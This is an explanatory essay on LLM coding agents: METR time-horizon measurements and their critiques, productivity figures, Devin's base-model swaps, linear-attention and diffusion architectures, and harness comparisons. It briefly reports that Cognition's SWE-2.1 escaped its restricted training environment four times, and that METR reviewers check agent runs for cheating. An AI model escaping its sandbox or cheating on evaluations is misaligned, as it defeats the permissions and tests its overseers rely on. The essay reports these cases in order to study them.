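Willison's date rests on one programmer's experience, though Andrej Karpathy changed his mind at about the same time. SWE-bench Verified scores show no jump, but they were already close to their ceiling. Figures from Anthropic fit the date better. Compared with 2021 to 2024, each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times as much in the second. METR's maintainer study includes no model from after September 2025, so it may overstate how often maintainers would reject current agents'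 work.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) took its figures from the same company report. Sundar Pichai said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of new code at Google. These percentages don't measure how much a person had to specify, correct or throw away.

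Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, estimated what eight times as much code means for research. In the simplest version of the model, total output is

output = codeᵝ × other workᵝ′, where β′ = 1 − β

and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and only the amount of code changes, eight times as much code raises output by √8, or about 2.8 times. AI may also write more lines for the same result. In METR's early trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a correction for this brings the estimate down to about two. Kwa's overall guess is 2.5.

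Anthropic itself was more cautious in April, saying that AI had not come close to doubling the overall pace of its progress and that the gains were mostly in engineering execution, not research judgement. The two estimates are compatible because progress also depends on computing power, which faster programming does not increase.

By the autumn, the estimate for overall progress had risen too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving instead of how much code its staff produced. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier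 pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

### Writing code and the rest of the job

Many programmers reply to such figures that writing code was never the hard part. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic version of this argument in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing those decisions in a form that a computer can run. Better languages and tools had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, so Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

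The argument has simple arithmetic behind it. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental and a tool removes all of it, productivity rises by a factor of

1/(1 − a)

A tenfold gain requires *a* to be 90%. If it is half, the most that perfect automatic coding can achieve is a doubling.

This limit applies to finished software that needs as much thought per line as before, so Anthropic's eightfold increase in code does not necessarily break it. Kwa suspects that some of the new code is barely useful. Researchers at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of a project's tasks or a complete second statistical analysis for a single check. Code like this needs little design, so people can produce much more of it without much extra thought.

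Agents clearly do most of the accidental part. Cognition, which has no reason to overstate the value of rival benchmarks, says that models have become very good at following long and careful specifications. One task with such a specification, in Terminal-Bench 4.0, is to write a version of a graph-comparison program that runs 5,000 times as fast. The specification includes exactly which behaviour to preserve and how the tests will measure speed.

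Agents also do some of the essential part. A bug report describes a symptom, and the agent has to find the cause and choose a fix that suits the rest of the program. FrontierCode 2.0 tests these choices directly, and Fable 5.2's result means that the best model makes them acceptably in about half of the attempts or more. Agents can also review people's work. One of Cognition's auditing agents found a security flaw in an open-source project's own code, and the company reported the flaw after a person had checked it. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, its agents and human engineers often agreed about what was wrong with a task, but the engineers identified weak tests more than twice as often.

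Critics have the better case when it comes to deciding what to build. Cognition reports that models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in. Edward Yang's calculator, with its unwanted telemetry, shows the same problem on a small scale. But generating code quickly can help people make these decisions. Brooks recommended building prototypes and growing programs in small stages, because clients rarely know what they want until they have tried something. A team that can have three working versions by the afternoon can choose between them instead of arguing over a specification.

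There is little evidence about maintenance on either side. FrontierCode and METR's reviewers evaluated each change when the agent submitted it, and nobody followed the code for a year to see how much work it took to maintain. The LOG_WARNING criterion is a maintainer's prediction of future trouble, based on experience. If agents continue to write more lines for the same function, people or other agents will have more to read whenever something breaks.

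The placeholder argument can still hold despite these gaps if premise 2 means that LLM agents write and test most software while people direct them, as already happens at Anthropic. If premise 2 means that agents can take over an engineer's whole job, the evidence is not enough to support it.

Greater skill would not make an LLM agent, or any successor to LLMs, responsible for the software it produces. Willison argues that developers must deliver code they have shown to work, however they produced it, because a computer cannot be held accountable. A company could let an agent release software without review, but customers would still hold the company responsible for the damage if the software failed.

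## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

FrontierCode measures the quality of an agent's changes, but not how large a job it can complete. METR, which also ran the developer trials, measures the size of a job by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. If the horizon keeps growing, LLM agents can take on more software engineering work, as premise 2 of the placeholder argument requires. If premise 1 is right and LLMs have a limit that scaling will not remove, the growth should eventually slow.

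### How the measurement works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable time, an expert's estimate often takes its place.
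3. An AI agent attempts each task about six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

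The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Here h is two hours, and β is 1 because making a task four times longer divides the odds by four. Real results don't lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable.

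The 80% horizon is much shorter because the odds of success have to rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and on a shallow curve that takes a much easier task. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes in this example. If β were one half, it would be 7.5 minutes. According to figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

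The gap is larger than a constant error rate would produce. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute, as in LeCun's formula, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So retrying would have helped with only some of the tasks it failed.

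The curve also does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and a constant-error formula to results on mathematics problems. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, although they imply different things about how success declines.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the figures in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives some of the old and new estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

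| Model | First estimate, in minutes | January 2026 estimate, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period from 2023 onwards dropped from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), and the estimate for 2024 onwards dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the change comes from the test itself.

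Models soon became too capable for the revised test as well. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

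METR then built longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months. If the seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the best horizon would now be about seven hours.

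### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The longest time horizon then was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains how much her forecast depended on which past trend she extended.

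| Assumed doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from five hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the trend since 2019 | 16 hours |
| 6 months, her rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| 118 days, the original paper's trend since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months, the trend in 2025 alone | 54 hours |

Cotra had raised her estimate a little to allow for the faster recent trend. But METR published its figure for Opus 4.6 only five weeks later, and the increase was already more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them on all six attempts. Cotra then guessed that by the end of 2026 agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

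The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her correction, but it comes from a different and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better. Cotra had good data and knew about the faster trends, yet she had to abandon her first forecast within weeks. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates for the arrival of a successor.

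Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Ten thousand 30-second arithmetic problems would take one person 83 hours, but they are not an 83-hour task, because different people could do them separately. METR therefore chooses tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Few software projects remain this interdependent for a year. If a manager can divide a long project into two-week pieces, agents with an 80-hour horizon might be able to complete projects of any size. Cotra thinks this will not fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

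### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but it would not change the doubling time if it affected all models equally.

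The data are weakest for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed completing only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction, since counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

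A few tasks can also change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and the model seems to be particularly good at the kind of optimisation problem in several of them. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticises the original test because a small number of tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests, determined the results for tasks a few hours long.

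A model's results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes, counting its failures as passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

A more basic assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *BRIDGE* (2026) found a strong relationship of this kind in METR's data, with human time explaining 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both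 are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a straight line on METR's chart need not mean steady growth in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no existing measure has units of equal size, so none can establish whether AI progress is exponential or stalling.

### Work that is hard to check

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions and need no knowledge of a company or its code, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study. They also did worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

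The November update therefore included work that depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The models had improved, but a design could evidently meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

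Earlier tests had found similar weaknesses. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise, though it solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. In September observations, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Cotra had estimated a 10% chance of full automation by the end of 2026, which she defined as a company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter.

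One explanation is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is hard to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right. This would be a limit of current training, not necessarily of LLMs. People also find these tasks hard to grade, so disagreement between judges could hide some of the models' progress.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is already enormous in ordinary research work. He compares 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal tasks with estimates based on METR's trend. For the same models, the trend gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes.

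Naam's source calculated the larger numbers in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so they are not METR measurements. Naam also considers the objection that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks nobody could complete. If a fifth of the requests in a company were impossible or too vague to satisfy, no agent could exceed 80% at any length. METR, by contrast, removes tasks with confusing descriptions. But vague requests are part of an engineer's job, as Yang's calculator illustrated, so Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts of unsupervised work.

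### Would a limit of language models be visible?

Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If LLMs were approaching a limit of their own, the line should flatten. METR's results show no flattening, and the estimated doubling time has shortened from seven months to 3.6 months.

Calculating a doubling time from METR's old and new figures could give a false result, because METR used different tasks for each. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours in November, which would be a doubling time of almost eight months. But the interval around the first figure is wide enough that the change could be anything from a fivefold increase to a decline.

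A real bend in the trend could also be hard to see, because once models solve most of the longest tasks, the data no longer separates a very good model from a slightly better one, and the result depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change again beyond the current range. If 50-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than 20-hour tasks, horizons will rise sharply even if the models have improved only a little. If they are much more difficult, the line will bend even if the models' progress hasn't slowed.

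The choice of tasks could also hide a limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of the metrics it examined, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their training. METR's tasks require no background knowledge, so they barely test whether fixed weights prevent an agent from learning a project over months. Critics who regard continual learning as the main limit would not expect it to appear on this chart. AI is also now speeding up the development of new models, as METR tentatively concluded about Anthropic, so extra research could keep the line straight for some time even if each improvement became harder to find.

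A bend in the trend would be convincing only if it appeared in several successive models from different companies, on a test that still contained many unsolved tasks. It would also take time to detect. If the doubling time went back to seven months tomorrow, a horizon of 27 hours would reach about 89 hours in a year, instead of 272 at the current pace. The two paths would take seven months to differ by a factor of two, which is the usual margin of error for a single model.

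The 80% horizon could help show what kind of limit it was. If the 50% horizon stayed at 27 hours while the 80% horizon rose from seven hours to 17, agents would be getting more reliable at tasks they could already do, but not managing longer ones. That would fit a limit on task length, though the cause might still be a shortage of computing power or good training tasks. If a different kind of system kept improving on the same tasks with similar resources, that would be much stronger evidence that the limit was specific to LLMs.

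Work that is hard to check may be a better place to look for such a limit, especially for the research version of the placeholder argument, which depends on research judgement. The ratings for designing evaluations have improved over the past year, so they show no plateau either. But two verbal ratings are not enough to establish a rate of progress, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure.

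## Changing the model inside a coding agent

On the swap reading of premise 3, companies will change only the backend when something better than an LLM arrives, and will keep their harnesses, tests and working habits. Nobody can test this directly until a successor exists, but developers already change backends every few months, and some recent models differ a good deal internally from the 2017 transformer.

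### What a backend has to provide

A harness sends the model text and gets text back, some of it as tool calls, without touching the model's weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5, which the company Cursor offers in its own programming tool. The model accepts up to 200,000 tokens of text, returns text, can call tools, and costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A harness could use any system that met these terms, however it worked inside.

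Models write their tool calls in different formats, so the software that runs the model usually translates them into a standard record for the harness, such as a request to read a named file. vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide to running one open-weight model, gives a start-up command with one setting that selects the translator for tool calls and another that selects the translator for reasoning. A model with a new format needs a new translator, but the harness can stay as it is.

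Speed and price also limit which models count as drop-in replacements. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that one model took about 104 steps per task in Anthropic's Claude Code, making one model request per step. A backend that took five seconds longer per request would add almost nine minutes to each task.

### Devin's changing models

Cognition has made such swaps in its agent Devin. It takes a model that another company has released with open weights, trains it further with reinforcement learning and offers the result in its products. The table gives figures for three releases, drawn from *SWE-1.7* by Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) and from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, makes the Kimi models, and the American company Thinking Machines makes Inkling-Small.

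| 2026 | Cognition's model | Base model | FrontierCode version | Base model's score | Score after Cognition's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| September | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| November | SWE-2 Flash | Inkling-Small | 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% |

Kimi K3 scored higher before Cognition trained it than SWE-1.7 did after training, so changing the base gained more than all of Cognition's work on the previous one. But SWE-2.1, released in late November, has the same base as SWE-2, so its improvement came from training alone. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a rise from 24.1% to 41.3% on version 2.0. A company that relies on such training has to repeat much of it whenever it changes the base.

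The extra training helps more on some benchmarks than on others. SWE-2.1 scored about twice as high as Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, but lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (50.0% versus 59.7%). Companies can also use several models at once. For security work, Cognition uses models such as Claude Mythos for deep scans and a version of SWE-2.1 for ordinary ones.

### Attention with a fixed-size memory

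Kimi K3 also differs from the usual transformer in how most of its layers handle earlier text. In ordinary attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The thousandth token takes a thousand comparisons, so a text of n tokens takes

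1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons in each attention unit. That is about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and five billion for 100,000. Ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much work, and the system also has to store every key and value.

Linear attention replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size, called the state. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give the basic update and the way the network reads the table:

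Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here S is the state, v, k and q are the value, key and query, and o is the output. The product vkᵀ is a table containing the product of each number in v with each number in k. Each token now takes the same amount of work, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose a program sets its timeout to 5 and its retry count to 7, with (1, 0) as the key for the timeout and (0, 1) as the key for the retry count. The state becomes (5, 7), and a query of (1, 0) returns 5. If the program later changes the timeout to 9, the basic rule adds 9 to the stored 5, and the same query returns 14 instead of 9.

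The delta rule, which dates from 1960, corrects this by first checking what the state already returns for the key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The part in brackets is the error, and β sets how much of it to correct. With β = 1, the error is 9 − 5 = 4, the state becomes (9, 7), and the query returns 9. Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1, which lets the network clear old material quickly when the subject changes.

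The table can still fill up, because a state with two columns has room for only two unrelated keys. If the program now stores the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the delta rule changes the state to (3.6, −0.2), and a query for the timeout returns 3.6. Real states are much larger, but they can fill up too. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a small model with Gated DeltaNet found a number hidden in 1,000 tokens of text every time, but only 30% of the time in 8,000 tokens. This would be a serious weakness in a coding agent, which often has to recall the exact name of a function it read much earlier.

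The delta rule is also one step of the usual method for training a network, applied to the state as the model reads. Such a model therefore learns during use, in a limited sense. But the state resets to zero with each new text, so the model doesn't gain the lasting improvement that critics of fixed weights have in mind.

### Hybrids and what they gain

Many designers combine the two kinds of layer, so that a minority of full-attention layers can look up exact details. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, three Gated DeltaNet layers come before each full-attention layer, so the 9-billion-weight version has 8 full-attention layers out of 32, and the largest has 15 out of 60. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that Moonshot compared several ratios using the same amount of computation and found that three to one worked best, with one to one close behind.

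Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made one of the cleaner comparisons in *Olmo Hybrid*. They trained a 7-billion-weight hybrid to match an existing model, Olmo 3, as closely as possible. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, but its results on code were mixed.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
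| Code, after the next stage of training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| A separate code test, after training on long texts | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Long-text test, at 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Long-text test, at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid also saves memory. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer stores 512 megabytes, or 128 in a common memory-saving version, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one. But three quarters of Olmo 3's layers already attended only to a limited window of earlier text, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers, so the study compares two memory-saving designs.

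The Chinese company MiniMax went back to full attention in October 2025 after trying a hybrid. Haohai Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that MiniMax's small hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but a larger one was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. MiniMax fixed that weakness, but Sun could not rule out others at a still larger scale. Linear attention also had less mature software and was more sensitive to rounding errors, though Sun thought these engineering problems looked solvable. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that in a separate test, limiting some layers to a window of the text lowered the score on a long-text task from 90 to 72. It also reports that MiniMax was nevertheless moving to sparse attention, which needs less computation, for its next model.

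### Hybrids in late 2026

Moonshot has since used a hybrid in a far larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Raschka counts 69 linear-attention layers among K3's 93 and calls the model a scaled-up version of an experimental one with 48 billion weights. In November's K3.1 Pro, each of the other 24 layers attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier positions for each new token, rather than to the whole text as in K3. Kimi acknowledged in its announcement of K3 that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

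SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 are both trained versions of K3, so Devin's own models already use mostly linear attention. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use it too.

GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai sells to programmers, has 34 linear-attention layers and 11 that select positions, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Liu and Han ran it in three harnesses, none of them Z.ai's, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 18 to 22 of them in each run. The harness didn't need to handle the model's hybrid design, but the programs that serve such models needed new code, because they must manage a hybrid's fixed-size states separately from its growing store of keys and values, as PyTorch describes.

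The speed of adoption supports Scott Alexander's claim that laboratories would adopt a new design quickly. Gated DeltaNet appeared in December 2024, and 19 months later a model with 2.8 trillion weights used a close relative of it. But these hybrids are still LLMs that learn to predict text and write one token at a time, so this swap was much easier than switching to a backend that worked differently.

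### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models go further by changing how the model writes. A common version starts with a row of blanks. At each step, the network computes token probabilities for all the blanks at once, fills in only the most probable tokens, and runs again on the partly completed text. It can use the text after a gap as well as the text before it, which helps when editing the middle of a program.

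Filling in 256 tokens over 16 steps means choosing an average of 16 tokens per step, whereas writing them one by one takes 256 steps. But tokens chosen in the same step can't depend on one another. For example, a line might be equally likely to be "start + 1" or "end − 1". If the model chooses the name and the rest of the line independently, it writes "start − 1" or "end + 1" half the time. Using more steps reduces such errors but makes generation slower.

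*Speculative Refinement* (2026) reports that a diffusion model with 8 billion weights scored 0% on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, when run for 16 steps. The paper attributes the score to Python's indentation rules, which the model had to work out from scratch, and argues that the test procedure hid the model's ability. It also tests a combined method: an ordinary LLM writes a draft, a program blanks out the tokens where the LLM's confidence was lowest, and the diffusion model fills them in again.

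Other research models are larger. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) examines six diffusion models for code, the largest with about 102 billion weights, mainly on short programming problems. A 2026 survey, *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, finds that researchers have also tested diffusion on repairing and editing code, where repeated revision should help most. But success on short problems is weak evidence that a model could do a job like Devin's, which can take hours of work on a large codebase.

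Some diffusion language models start out as ordinary LLMs. *PSD* (2026) describes one that its developers converted by training an existing model on another 700 billion tokens. All diffusion language models learn from text to predict missing tokens, so they are LLMs under the broad definition based on pretraining, even though they don't write from left to right.

Standard testing software does assume that order. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) used special code to generate text with diffusion models because the usual programs for running coding tests could not. It then scored the finished answers with the same tools it used for ordinary LLMs, so the way a model wrote a program made no difference to the scoring.

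### Is it the model or the harness?

If a harness had a large effect on results with every model, a company would have good reason to keep it when replacing the model. Liu and Han tested this with seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated identical runs, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time.

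Repeating a run typically changed the result on 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No harness was best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 tasks in all three harnesses, and the weakest model solved between 10 and 15. With only 45 tasks, the study could easily miss a difference of several points between harnesses. On a larger set, however, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

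*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports similar results on different tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the study compares only a few strong models. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most eight percentage points.

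Harnesses matter much more when the model is short of something it needs. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and about eight minutes per attempt. With a harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent stalled, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. The same harness helped three other models without adjustment. OpenAI's adapter also led to much higher ARC-AGI-3 scores by preserving a model's reasoning between moves, which the standard harness did not do.

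These results are consistent with each other if any competent harness provides the essentials and further refinements add little. If so, a successor could probably start work in an existing harness, but the harness would contribute only a small part of its success.

### Models trained for one harness

Training a model together with a harness makes later swaps harder, because the model can learn that harness's exact tools and conventions. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. The base models varied far less between harnesses.

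This could delay a successor. Its first version would compete with LLMs already trained to use existing tools, so it might score worse even if it was better at solving unfamiliar problems. Companies could train it on the same tools, as Cognition did with each new base model, but only if it could learn from that kind of practice.

Small assumptions in a harness can also hurt one model but not others. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight or nine points below the other two harnesses. The model's responses sometimes hit a length limit and broke off. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and nearly every attempt that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Instructions can fail in a similar way, as they did with the first models Valente tried in Ark.

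Scores also depend on the code that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness, using the same model each time, scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A successor could therefore look hopeless in an early test when the only fault was in a few hundred lines of connecting code.

### Harness code that stops being useful

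Better models can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo did much better with SWE-agent's special tools than with an ordinary command line. SWE-agent's developers now also offer mini-SWE-agent, which uses the command line instead. Claude Opus 5.5 does about as well with mini-SWE-agent as with Claude Code's much larger set of tools.

Liu and Han then changed Claude Code while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the model. In separate tests, they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, and used a release from a year earlier. Each version solved as many of the 45 hard tasks as the normal version, give or take one. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 35 successive releases of a harness brought no significant improvement with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

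This weakens the idea that the tools built for LLMs will be useful to a successor. If Opus 5 can already do without much of Claude Code, a more capable system probably could too. The tools that remain useful would mostly be ones programmers had before LLMs, such as compilers, tests and version control.

### What a backend without language could use

The table covers a backend that does not work in words, such as one built around a world model. Nobody has tried such a swap, so the entries are judgements about what each part requires.

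| Part of the agent | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Tests and compilers | Yes, because they check the program and not the way somebody wrote it |
| Version control | Yes, as long as the backend changes files |
| Permissions | Mostly, because they limit which files, programs and networks the agent can reach |
| Logs | Partly: they would still record actions, but not reasons that the backend never put into words |
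| Instructions, tool descriptions and notes | Only with a component that translates them |
| Shortening of old conversation | No, unless the backend also keeps its history as text |

Permissions would need to be strong as well as compatible. During training, Cognition's SWE-2.1 found new ways out of its restricted environment four times, even after the company had searched hard for weaknesses. A more capable successor could find more ways out.

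Dependence on text is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. Programs, error messages and bug reports are all text, so any system that does software engineering has to handle text. A developer could pair a backend that plans without words with an LLM that reads requests and writes tool calls. The LLM would then be one component of the later system, and the old harness might hardly need to change.

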